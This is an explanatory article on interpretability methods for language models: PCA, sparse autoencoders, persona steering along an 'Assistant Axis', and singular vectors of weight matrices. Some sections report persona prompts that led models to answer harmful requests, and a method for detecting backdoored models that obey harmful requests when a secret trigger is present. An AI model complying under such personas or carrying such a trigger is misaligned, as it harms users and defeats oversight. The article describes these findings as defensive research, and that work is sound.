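Delisle and Tan call this ratio the dominance factor. If w₁ is 0.97, the factor is 1/0.03, or about 33, so an SAE that leaves 0.5% of the total variance unexplained misses about 17% of the variance outside PC1. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all the models they measured.

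In Qwen-2.5-7B, the extreme case, only 0.112% of the activation variance lies outside PC1. The SAE leaves 33% of that unexplained, or about 0.04% of the total, so it explains 99.96% of the variance overall. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and nothing else would still explain 99.89%.

How much this affects published SAEs depends on how their developers prepared the data. The median ratio of the two errors was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, but only 1.02 to 1.05 for three other collections. One of the three, OpenAI's collection for GPT-2, rescales every activation vector to the same length first. On the activations before rescaling, the ratio for the same GPT-2 dictionary was 10.9.

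### Why different SAEs rebuild PC1 differently

Delisle and Tan mainly trained TopK SAEs, which rebuild each activation from at most 64 directions in the dictionary. These SAEs don't limit how strong each direction can be, so they can rebuild a single strong component in many equally good ways.

Suppose an activation is a·v, where v is the unit vector along PC1, and let u be any unit vector at right angles to v. An SAE could learn v itself. It could also learn two tilted directions,

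d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

and use each with strength a/(2 cos θ). The parts along u cancel, and the sum is exactly a·v. This works for any u and any angle θ below 90 degrees, so the training objective has no reason to prefer one solution, and runs with different seeds end up with different ones.

The cancellation also makes these directions look more important than they are. Researchers often rank SAE features by ablating each one and measuring the damage. In the example, removing both tilted directions leaves a squared error of a², because the whole component is gone. Removing only one leaves a²/(4 cos²θ). If cos θ is 0.25, this is 4a², four times as much, because the remaining direction's large component along u is no longer cancelled.

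To test whether this happens, they compared features across runs and counted a feature as shared if some direction in the other run's dictionary had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. In the five most affected models, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, whereas 19 to 27 would be expected among 50 features chosen at random. The features that partly aligned with PC1 made up about 1% of each dictionary and almost never recurred.

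Two further experiments support the explanation. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside PC1 did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature, as expected if the damage comes from broken cancellation. A penalty on the total strength of the active directions should also favour v itself over the tilted pair, which needs a total strength of a/cos θ instead of a. In GPT-2, 6.4% of the top 50 features recurred without this penalty and 94.9% recurred with it, while the number of active directions and the error outside PC1 barely changed.

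Delisle and Tan propose a simpler remedy, which they call bypass. They subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. For an existing SAE, leaving out features that align with PC1 can improve the ranking by a similar amount without retraining.

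The new rankings were also more useful for changing a model's behaviour. In one test, the researchers edited five of the top 50 features to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, the edits never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With bypass, they worked in 7%, 38% and 2% of cases, respectively.

PC1 seems to be the only component that makes the top-ranked features differ between runs. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the share of recurring top features from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 49 more components did not clearly raise it further. Bypass also has little effect on the dictionary as a whole. Between 44% and 68% of all features recurred with or without it, so massive activations explain why the top-ranked features differ between runs, but not why so many others do.

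### What PCA finds once PC1 is gone

In ordinary text, the variance outside PC1 is spread over many components. Delisle and Tan found that the next 64 PCs left 54% of this variance unexplained in GPT-2, 59% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 74% in Pythia-6.9B. In the yeast data, by contrast, a few components captured most of the variation.

SAEs did much better with the same number of coefficients, leaving 14%, 32% and 28% unexplained. This is consistent with the Eckart–Young theorem, which applies when every row uses the same k directions, whereas an SAE can use a different 64 directions for each token. Selecting the 64 largest principal components separately for each token reduced PCA's error in GPT-2 from 54% to 36%, closing less than half of the gap to the SAE. The rest of the gap is probably because the SAE's dictionary has four times as many directions as the activations have dimensions, and those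 directions don't have to be orthogonal.

Text contains many patterns that each appear in only some tokens. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most across all tokens, so a single principal component is likely to mix several patterns.

### PCA on contrasting prompts

Making the inputs differ in a single respect can give a more meaningful component. A researcher writes pairs of prompts, such as one that asks a model to answer honestly and one that asks it to answer dishonestly, and subtracts the second activation from the first. This cancels whatever the two prompts share, including most of the effect of massive activations if these have the same values in both. Zou and colleagues popularised this approach in 2023 under the name representation engineering, using the leading PC of the differences as the direction for the concept.

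Centring matters here more than usual. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and d̄ the average over n pairs. The sum of squares of the differences along a unit vector v is

Σ(vᵀdᵢ)² = n(vᵀd̄)² + Σ(vᵀ(dᵢ − d̄))²

The first term measures what all the pairs have in common, which is the concept if the prompts are well designed. The second measures how the pairs vary around this shared part. Centring the differences removes the first term, which also removes the direction the researcher was looking for.

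For example, take four pairs with differences (4,3), (4,−3), (4,3) and (4,−3), which average (4,0). Without centring, the sums of squares along the two axes are 64 and 36, so the leading component is (1,0), as it should be. Centring changes the sums to 0 and 36, so the leading component becomes (0,1). A researcher can avoid this by flipping the sign of a random half of the differences, which brings their average close to zero without changing the uncentred sums of squares.

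PCA can still pick the wrong direction if the differences vary too much between pairs. If they are (4,5), (4,−5), (4,5) and (4,−5), the sums of squares along the two axes are 64 and 100, so even uncentred PCA returns (0,1). The plain average is still (4,0). The average takes into account which prompt in each pair had the concept, while PCA uses only the size of the variation, so there is little reason to prefer PCA when those labels are available.

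### The Assistant Axis

PCA is more useful when researchers don't know in advance which contrast to look for. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used it to map how a chatbot's activations differ across the characters it can play. Developers train a chatbot to behave as a helpful assistant, but it can also take on other roles.

They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of another language model, they wrote a list of 275 roles, such as reviewer, bard and ghost. They gave each model five instructions for each role and asked it the same 240 questions under each instruction, producing 1,200 responses per role. They then used a language model to classify each response as fully adopting the role, partly adopting it while still identifying as an AI, or not adopting it. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens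 in the responses that fully adopted the role, and separately over those in the responses that partly adopted it. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model. They subtracted the overall mean from these vectors and applied PCA.

The first 4 components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma, the first 8 in Qwen and the first 19 in Llama. This doesn't mean that the activations as a whole have so few dimensions, because averaging over thousands of tokens removes most of the variation due to individual words, and all the roles answered the same questions. The same components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in ordinary chat responses.

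PC1 had roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end, and bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. Lu and colleagues suspected that it measured similarity to the default assistant. To check, they took the model's activations when it had no role to play and projected them onto each component. On PC1, these activations fell 3% of the way in from the nearer end of the range of roles. On the next nine components, they fell 27% to 50% of the way in, much closer to the middle.

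PC1 was also similar across models. Different networks have different activation spaces, so their PCs cannot be compared directly, but the positions of the same roles along them can be. For each pair of models, the correlation between these positions on PC1 was above 0.92. The agreement was weaker on later components. On PC2, Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with either was below 0.61. On PC3, Gemma had almost nothing in common with the other two.

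The design of the experiment may have helped to produce this PC1. The vectors included both full and partial role-play, and a model in partial role-play still says it is an AI, so the data already contained a contrast between assistant and character. The choice of roles also matters. If the list contained only professions, with no ghosts or bards, another contrast might come first. A second analysis, which used 240 character traits instead of roles, partly answers the concern about partial role-play. Its vectors measured the difference between prompts encouraging a trait and prompts discouraging it. Its PC1 ran from traits such as conscientious and calm to traits such as flippant and bitter, which again resembles a contrast between the assistant and other characters.

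Lu and colleagues also found nearly the same components in the base version of Gemma, which has no chatbot training, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 for the top three. This suggests that the axis comes largely from pre-training, but the base model was run on text that the chatbot version had generated, so some of the similarity may come from the text.

### Steering along the axis

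Lu and colleagues intervened along a direction they named the Assistant Axis, rather than along PC1. They computed it by subtracting the average of the vectors for full role-play from the default assistant's average activation. At the middle layer, its cosine with PC1 was above 0.71 in every model, far more than the 0.014 or so that is typical of two random directions in 5,000 dimensions. But a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of 45 degrees, so results for the axis are only indirect evidence about PC1. The paper reports that the axis and PC1 worked equally well in the interventions, but recommends the difference of averages for other models because their PC1 might not be the same contrast.

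Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model generates text. Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen, for example, claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo. Stronger steering shifted Llama and Gemma to mystical, poetic prose.

Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers to 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. The reduction came mostly from the models redirecting the question to something harmless.

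Constant steering also changes responses that were fine to begin with, so the researchers developed a conditional version, which they call activation capping. If v is the unit vector along the axis and τ a threshold, it changes each activation h to

h − v · min(vᵀh − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, an activation at 3 on the axis moves up to 5, and one at 7 stays where it is. Applying this floor to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of general ability.

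The models' positions on the axis also varied across conversations that weren't used to build it. The models stayed near the assistant's end while helping simulated users with code or writing, but drifted away during conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. Much of this movement follows the user's latest message, whose content alone predicted the model's next position with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77. A model's position may therefore reflect the kind of request as much as any lasting change of character.

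It is also not a measure of harmfulness. A model's position after one turn correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it gave a harmful answer in the next turn. The angel and demon roles were at similar distances from the assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

These results make the Assistant Axis better supported than most interpretations of a PC. It recurs in three models, fits a default state that the researchers could identify independently, and changes behaviour in the predicted direction. The labels for the lower components lack this support. Lu and colleagues based them mainly on the roles at each end, and say that understanding these components properly would require steering experiments.

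### Why PCA does well on some benchmarks and badly on others

Barez and colleagues report mixed benchmark results for PCA, but these come from different kinds of task. PCA did poorly at detection and steering in AxBench (2025), but in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) it sometimes beat SAEs at localisation (finding where a model holds information).

To detect a concept, a method needs a direction that separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. A concept that appears in few tokens adds little variance, so PCA may rank it far down or mix it with other concepts. Steering along a mixed direction changes several properties at once. For both detection and steering, methods that learn from labelled examples can ignore variance unrelated to the concept.

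Localisation is an easier task for principal components. These tests typically use short prompts from a template that differ in only a few ways, so the relevant information is likely to account for much of the variance. The method can also use several components together, so none of them has to match the information individually as long as they span the right subspace, just as the yeast cycle occupied a plane and not a single axis. An SAE trained on general text, by contrast, may split the same information among many features or miss some of it.

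In Delisle and Tan's text-classification tests, classifiers that used the 20 most informative SAE features reached 74% to 81% accuracy. Classifiers trained on the whole activation did better in every model, by about five to seven percentage points. SAEs are clearly better than PCA at rebuilding activations from a few directions, but someone who already has labelled examples of a concept will usually detect it more accurately by training a classifier on the whole activation.

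## What do the singular vectors of weight matrices represent?

Unlike the principal components of activations, the singular vectors of a weight matrix don't depend on a choice of texts. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI company Conjecture proposed a simple way to interpret these vectors, and found that most of the leading ones in the later layers of GPT-2 seemed to have a recognisable theme. Later studies tested whether the vectors also affect what a model does.

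### Singular vectors as lists of tokens

The last step of a language model multiplies the final residual vector by an unembedding matrix W_U to give one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token. For any direction u in the residual stream, W_U u lists how much each logit would change if we added u to the final vector, ignoring the last normalisation step.

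Millidge and Black decomposed the OV matrices and both MLP matrices of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. They multiplied the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream by the unembedding matrix and read the tokens with the highest scores. In one late attention head, the second vector gave words about writing, the fifth and sixth words about newspapers and journals, and the seventh words about social media. In another head, a vector gave words about fire and its negative gave words about ice. They estimated that 70–80% of the top 50 vectors in the later layers were highly interpretable. Most vectors in the first few layers were not, and the method had much less success with QK matrices.

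The first singular vector was usually an exception because it mostly separated common tokens from rare ones. Davis Brown reported a similar result for VGG-16, an image-recognition network in which the top direction tended to represent a fur or hair texture common to many kinds of image. As in the yeast data, the largest mode may describe a shared background.

Millidge and Black spent about six hours judging 960 singular vectors from the MLP input matrices by hand, and counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 singular vectors of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check each label. The share of interpretable vectors often rose from 40–50% in the early layers to 80–90% in the later ones. In the hand labels, the share was low for the first vector, peaked in the middle ranks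 and then fell, but GPT-3's labels showed no such pattern. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for unrelated words, which the second prompt only partly corrected.

Labels like these need a baseline, because people can find a theme in many lists of words. Millidge and Black applied their method to random matrices and found no themes. This shows that trained matrices differ from random ones, but not that their singular vectors are easier to interpret than other directions in the same matrices. An OV matrix in GPT-2 writes to only 64 dimensions. If a head deals mainly with publishing, any direction within those 64 dimensions might give a coherent list. A better test would mix singular vectors with random directions from the same 64 dimensions and have someone label them without knowing which are which. This comparison is especially important because many of the singular values were close together,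 which makes the individual vectors unstable.

A coherent token list also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Millidge and Black tested this by subtracting single modes, σuvᵀ, from a head's OV matrix. After a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire", removing the fire mode lowered the probability of "fire" more than removing other modes did, and removing the ice mode raised it. However, the head was in one of the last layers, where a token list should predict the effect almost by definition. Removing a single mode also rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

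### Signals between attention heads

A stronger test is to predict from the weights how two parts of a model interact, and then interfere with that interaction. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) did this in *Talking Heads* with a circuit, a group of components that together perform a task, which Wang and colleagues had already mapped in GPT-2 Small. The circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. Some attention heads detect the repeated name. Four "inhibition heads" pass this information to a "mover head", which copies a name to the output. The mover head then attends less to the repeated name.

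To find the signal, Merullo and colleagues adapted a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed for how strongly one head's output feeds into another. If A is the OV matrix of the earlier head and B the QK matrix of the later one, the score is

‖AᵀB‖ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For whole matrices the score was mostly noise, and heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random ones. The result was much clearer when they replaced A with one of its modes, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The singular value then cancels and the score becomes

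sᵢ = ‖Bᵀuᵢ‖ / ‖B‖

which measures how strongly the later head responds to the direction uᵢ that the mode writes.

The whole-matrix score can hide a high-scoring mode because its square is the average of the sᵢ² over all modes, weighted by σᵢ². If a head has 64 equally strong modes and one scores three times as high as the others, the average of the squares is (9 + 63)/64 = 1.125 times what it would be without that mode. The score for the whole head is therefore only about 6% higher.

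In one inhibition head, one mode scored five standard deviations above the average for the head's modes. Setting the highest-scoring mode's singular value to zero generally weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%, but had little effect in one of the four heads. The researchers then replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of the direction its mode writes. Low multiples made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence and high multiples made it avoid the second, whatever the names were, so the mode seems to represent a name's position rather than the name itself. Random heads and other modes did not have this effect.

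Interventions like this can mislead, because changing activations along one direction can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues had described this problem and proposed two measures to detect it. Merullo and colleagues replaced the activations along the inhibition modes with those from a slightly different sentence, which removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and changed its answer in 35% of cases. On the same measures, Makelov and colleagues had reported −8% and 0% for a baseline, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for the task. The modes taken from the weights thus came fairly close to the optimised direction.

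The same modes also affected a different task, in which a prompt lists several objects, repeats all but one in a new order, and asks for the missing one. Different regions of the space spanned by three modes directed the mover head to objects at different positions in the list. With about nine or ten objects, these regions became small and fragmented. Setting the modes to a suitable region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects, and to about 51% for eight. The researchers chose the region using the position of the correct answer, so this isn't a practical way to improve the model, but it shows that the modes influence which item the model retrieves.

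The evidence comes from interventions, but it covers small models and mostly a circuit that researchers already understood. The method also failed to find a clear signal where one head affects the keys of another. It is harder to apply to models such as Llama and Qwen, which rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on a token's position. Each head in these models has a different QK matrix for every distance between two tokens, so there is no single matrix to decompose. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* later presented a way to find low-dimensional signals with a provable causal effect on attention. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* says there had been no sound justification for expecting singular vectors to match such signals.

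### How many directions does a task need?

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, searched the whole of GPT-2 Small for the singular directions that matter to a task. The model's linear maps add a fixed bias b, so their output is Wx + b, and an SVD of W alone would ignore b. To include it, they appended a 1 to the input and b to the matrix as an extra column:

(W b)(x; 1) = Wx + b

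For attention scores, both the query and the key have a bias, so the QK matrix gains an extra row and column. Each head then has 64 QK directions and 65 OV directions.

They gave every direction i a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, called a mask value. In the OV and MLP matrices, a direction with mask value m receives the input

m·x + (1 − m)·x′

where x comes from the original prompt and x′ from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. In the QK matrices, the mask value simply scales the direction. With the model's weights fixed, they trained the mask values to minimise

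KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σ mᵢ

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the masked model's predictions p_m are from the original predictions p, and is zero when they are the same. The second term favours masks that keep few directions.

They tested the method on the task with two names and on two others. In one, the model completes a range of years, such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13", with a later year. In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" to match a name.

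| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full model | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70% and 79% | 77% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75% and 77% | 86% |

The masked model reproduces the original well for pronouns and less well for names. The low agreement for years is partly due to the task, since any later year is correct and the masked model can choose a different one from the original without making a mistake. Even the small percentages represent many directions, because GPT-2 Small has about 37,000 of them. If the percentages apply to the whole model, the task with two names still needs about 3,200.

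Using the singular directions with high mask values kept the predictions much closer to the original than using those with the largest singular values or randomly chosen ones. The size of a singular value is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction matters for a task. But all three sets consist of singular vectors, so the comparison doesn't show that singular vectors are better units than other directions. One could test that by randomly rotating the axes within each matrix and training a new mask on the rotated axes.

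Ahmad and colleagues also interpreted individual directions within one mover head. One direction gave high attention scores to names and low scores to verbs, while another responded almost only to the first token of the text. They based these interpretations on patterns in the test prompts, and they acknowledge that they have not established the causal role of every direction.

In the pronoun task, one direction is readable but doesn't help the model. This direction, the largest singular vector of one head in the last layer, has "herself", "Her" and "her" as its top tokens, but its mask value is only 0.000013. Its average activation is 0.755 in prompts about men and 0.774 in prompts about women, so it gives the model almost no information about which pronoun to choose. In another head, a direction with similar top tokens has an average activation of −0.273 for men and 0.652 for women, and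 its mask value is 1.

The method replaces the input to a masked direction with the input from an altered prompt, so it detects directions whose values differ between prompts and misses those that have a large but constant effect. For the first direction, the two inputs are nearly the same, so its tiny mask value doesn't mean that the model could do without it.

To test causation, the researchers replaced the activations of a set of gender-related directions with the averages for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength of the directions raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and at five times the normal strength both were 100%. The paper's claim of perfect control therefore depends on amplification. The researchers also added the change directly to the final residual vector, so a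 strong enough push towards "she" was bound to produce "she". The results at normal strength are better evidence of what the model does on its own.

### Modes of the MLP

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) proposes using SVD to explain the MLPs of GPT-2 models. The paper calls each mode a detector–effector unit, where the detector is the input direction and the effector is the output direction. It also introduces subspace contribution analysis, which measures each unit's direct causal contribution to the model's prediction.

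Xue and Andrzejak report that their method finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude more efficiently than SAEs and cross-layer transcoders (models trained to imitate a network's MLPs using sparse features). A large gain in efficiency is plausible because SVD requires no training, and SVD also avoids the errors that an imitation introduces. But efficiency isn't evidence that the modes are as informative as the features these other methods learn. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small has at most 768 modes, while an SAE can learn many more directions. Also, because there is a nonlinear function between an MLP's two matrices, a mode of the first generally doesn't feed into a single mode of the second.

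In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested whether decomposing a whole weight matrix is the best approach. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model with about 2 billion parameters. They split each weight matrix into blocks of columns, called tiles, often 512 columns wide, and usually kept the top two modes of each tile. They compared these modes with columns of the matrix, random directions, and the same number of modes from the whole matrix.

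Their main measure was the average share of a matrix's squared output length that lies along a direction, minus the share along a random direction. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, this was 0.122 for the tiled modes and 0.015 for the whole-matrix modes. For the attention output matrix in the same layer, it was 0.202 and 0.090, respectively.

But this comparison is biased towards tiling. Whole-matrix modes are orthogonal, so their shares of any output add up to at most 1. With the standard settings, the MLP output matrix has 18 tiles with two modes each, and the average share of 36 orthogonal directions cannot exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. Modes from different tiles can point in similar directions, so their average can count the same part of the output several times. The value of 0.122 is possible only if the tiled modes overlap a great deal. Manvi and Tajreen also found that extra modes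 per tile were mostly redundant.

The researchers report that the method passed their tests on all 182 matrices, covering seven kinds of matrix in each of 26 layers. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the software tried several tile sizes and kept the best passing result. For two kinds of matrix, the original weights failed and the researchers used adjusted versions. Some thresholds were also very low. The steering test, for example, required a rank correlation of only 0.05.

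The steering test is more useful than the pass rate. Manvi and Tajreen added a mode's output direction to the residual stream and compared the change in the logits with the change predicted by the unembedding matrix. They did not give the modes human-readable labels. For the MLP output matrices, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, mostly moderate in the middle of the model, and about 0.91 in the last layer. The prediction is accurate only if later layers leave the direction unchanged, which is closer to true near the end of the model. A list of top tokens is therefore a poor guide to what a direction in an early layer does, even when the list is coherent.

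Another option is to change the MLP so that an exact decomposition is possible. A bilinear MLP has no separate nonlinear function. It computes two linear maps of the input, Wx and Vx, and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate. If wₖ and vₖ are the kth rows of W and V, written as columns, the output along any direction a is

Σ aₖ(wₖᵀx)(vₖᵀx) = xᵀQx, with Q = ½ Σ aₖ(wₖvₖᵀ + vₖwₖᵀ)

Since Q is symmetric, it has orthogonal eigenvectors qᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and

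xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(qᵢᵀx)²

The output is exactly the sum of one term per eigenvector. For example, if the output is x₁x₂, the eigenvectors lie along (1,1) and (1,−1), so x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². An ordinary MLP has no such decomposition, because its nonlinear function mixes the effects of different input directions.

Researchers reported in 2025 that the eigenvectors of bilinear MLPs showed interpretable low-rank structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. They could use the weights alone to construct inputs that fooled an image classifier, detect overfitting and find small circuits in a language model. The method only works on models trained with bilinear MLPs, so it doesn't explain existing models that use other nonlinear functions.

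### The change made by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a purpose. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, decomposed the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

The form of the gradient gives good reason to expect meaningful modes in this difference. If a layer computes y = Wx and L is the training loss, the gradient with respect to W for a single token is (∂L/∂y)xᵀ, a matrix of rank one. It links the input x to the change in output that would reduce the loss. When many training examples have similar inputs and need similar changes in output, their contributions add up and can form a strong mode of ΔW.

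Zhong and Raghunathan kept the top 20 output directions of ΔW for each layer's attention output matrix and another 20 for its MLP output matrix. They recorded the range of cosine similarities between each direction and the model's activations in normal use, and flagged any input whose similarity fell outside the range for any direction. After n − 1 normal inputs, the next normal input has a chance of about 2/n of setting a new maximum or minimum along a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which falls as the number of inputs grows.

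They tested this on models with backdoors, which obey harmful requests when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of responses to prompts with the trigger, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. False alarms stayed below 1%. The researchers attribute the 67% result to trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that were also common in normal conversations, and the method did much better when they repeated the test with other words. For models that developers had fine-tuned to forget certain topics, the method flagged between 36% and 95% of responses to questions about those topics.

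Unlike PCA of activations, the method does not need many examples of the behaviour. In one of the models, PCA separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts when the data contained 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it contained 10. On AxBench, PCA's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) similarly fell from 0.695 when half the examples contained the concept to 0.038 when 1% did. Rare triggers, like the liver samples, add little variance, but training on them can still leave a strong mode in the weights.

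Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to look for unknown effects of fine-tuning in OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 summarise those with the most extreme values along each direction. For Qwen, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. In a separate test with 50 prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The summary counts correctly predicted that Qwen would use emoji most often, but not the order of the other two.

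OLMo's public training data allowed another check. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of its fine-tuning examples were about politics, but no direction received a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic may not change a model's behaviour, and recommend testing the behaviour directly. The method can also miss an effect that doesn't show up in the conversations used for the audit.

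These models are far larger than GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and the backdoor results don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a vector. But those results concern the modes of the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same method to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

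## When should a singular vector match a feature the network uses?

In GPT-2 Small, some modes match a signal carried between two attention heads, but a general argument suggests that such matches should be rare. A matrix that acts on vectors of width d has at most d right singular vectors, all orthogonal. A network in superposition has more than d features, and these overlap, so no orthogonal set can match them all.

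Overlap causes trouble even with two features. Suppose f₁ and f₂ have length one, lie 60 degrees apart, and occur independently with the same variance s². The covariance of the activations is

C = s²(f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ)

Multiplying by C scales f₁ + f₂ by s²(1 + cos 60°) = 1.5s² and f₁ − f₂ by 0.5s². The principal components therefore lie along the sum and the difference, with 75% and 25% of the variance. PC1 is 30 degrees from both features, and PC2 is 60 degrees from the line through either one, so PCA recovers neither feature. The same happens with a weight matrix W that reads both features equally strongly and sends them to perpendicular outputs, because WᵀW is then f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ.

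A difference in strength improves the match only for the stronger feature. If f₁ has nine times the variance of f₂, PC1 lies within 3 degrees of f₁. But PC2 must be perpendicular to PC1, so it is 33 degrees from f₂.

PCA also can't give each feature its own component when there are more features than dimensions. For example, if three equally strong features lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, their covariance is a multiple of the identity, and any two perpendicular axes in the plane are valid components. An SAE's dictionary can hold more directions than there are dimensions, and they don't have to be perpendicular. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares PCA with a sparse dictionary on the unembedding matrix of Pythia-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions. PCA would need roughly 1,360 to 1,660 components to explain as much variance as the dictionary. The paper warns that this isn't a ranking,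 because the two methods had different budgets, and that a better reconstruction doesn't prove that the dictionary contains the network's own features.

### A toy model with known features

The objection concerns all the features in a network, but a single attention head may need only a few of them. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, by Gabriel Franco, Carson Loughridge and Mark Crovella, tests this possibility in a small artificial model whose features the researchers can observe directly.

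Each token in the model is a vector r = Wf. The columns of W are the feature directions, and f lists the strength of each feature, which is zero if the feature is absent and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model has two tasks. The first is to recover the strengths from the token, using f′ = ReLU(Wᵀr + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second uses an attention head with QK matrix Ω, which gives each key token s the score rᵀΩs. Softmax turns these scores into shares of attention that add up to 1.

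The researchers chose which pairs of features should attract attention. If feature i in the query token should attend to feature j in the key token with strength Tᵢⱼ, the target score is the sum of Tᵢⱼfᵢ⁽ʳ⁾fⱼ⁽ˢ⁾ over all pairs. The training loss is

L = ‖f − f′‖² + λ · CE

where CE is the cross-entropy between the head's attention and the target attention, and λ sets its weight. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together.

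In the first experiment, the model had 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without the attention head, the features formed ten pairs of opposites, one pair per dimension. This arrangement is isotropic, meaning that WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity. The head was then added with a single relevant pair of features, w₀ in the query and w₁ in the key. After training, Ω had only one large singular value, with its left singular vector aligned with w₀ and its right singular vector aligned with w₁. Both features had also become perpendicular to all the others.

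A larger model had 100 features in 50 dimensions, with 20 relevant pairs whose target strengths ranged from 26 to 7. All 40 relevant features aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target strengths. Alignment also occurred with other random seeds, head sizes and values of λ. It failed when feature frequency was around 4% or less, because the relevant pairs then occurred too rarely for the model to learn them.

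The head can also have more relevant pairs than dimensions. With 5 dimensions and up to 10 pairs, the strongest pairs still had their own singular vectors, but the weakest shared the last one, so the head could no longer distinguish them. The counting objection still applies within a head, but in this model it mainly affects the features that matter least to attention.

### Why the vectors align

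For a single relevant pair, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella proved that training with fixed features has a unique optimum:

Ω* = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

Here α is a positive constant. Σ_X is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all the query features and acts as their covariance, and Σ_Y is the same for the key features. The matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors are proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁. If the features are isotropic, both covariances are multiples of the identity, so the singular vectors align exactly with x₁ and y₁.

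The inverse covariance appears because a good detector should respond to x₁ and as little as possible to everything else. In the example with two features 60 degrees apart, Σ_X⁻¹f₁ is perpendicular to f₂, so it detects f₁ perfectly even though it points 30 degrees away from f₁. Multiplying it by Σ_X gives f₁ back. The detector and the feature point the same way when f₁ is an eigenvector of Σ_X. This is always true under isotropy, and also when the feature is perpendicular to all the others, however those are arranged.

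The researchers defined the target attention with a "teacher" matrix that already had this form, and proved that training recovers the teacher. The inverse covariances therefore come from the definition of the teacher, not from the training. This definition is a natural choice, because the same matrix is the least-squares fit to a score of 1 for the relevant pair and 0 for every other pair.

A second theorem covers features that are nearly isotropic. Let ε be the largest relative deviation of the covariance from a multiple of the identity, and suppose it is the same for queries and keys. The sine of the angle between the singular vector and the feature is then less than

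τ/(1 − τ), with τ = 4ε² + 4ε

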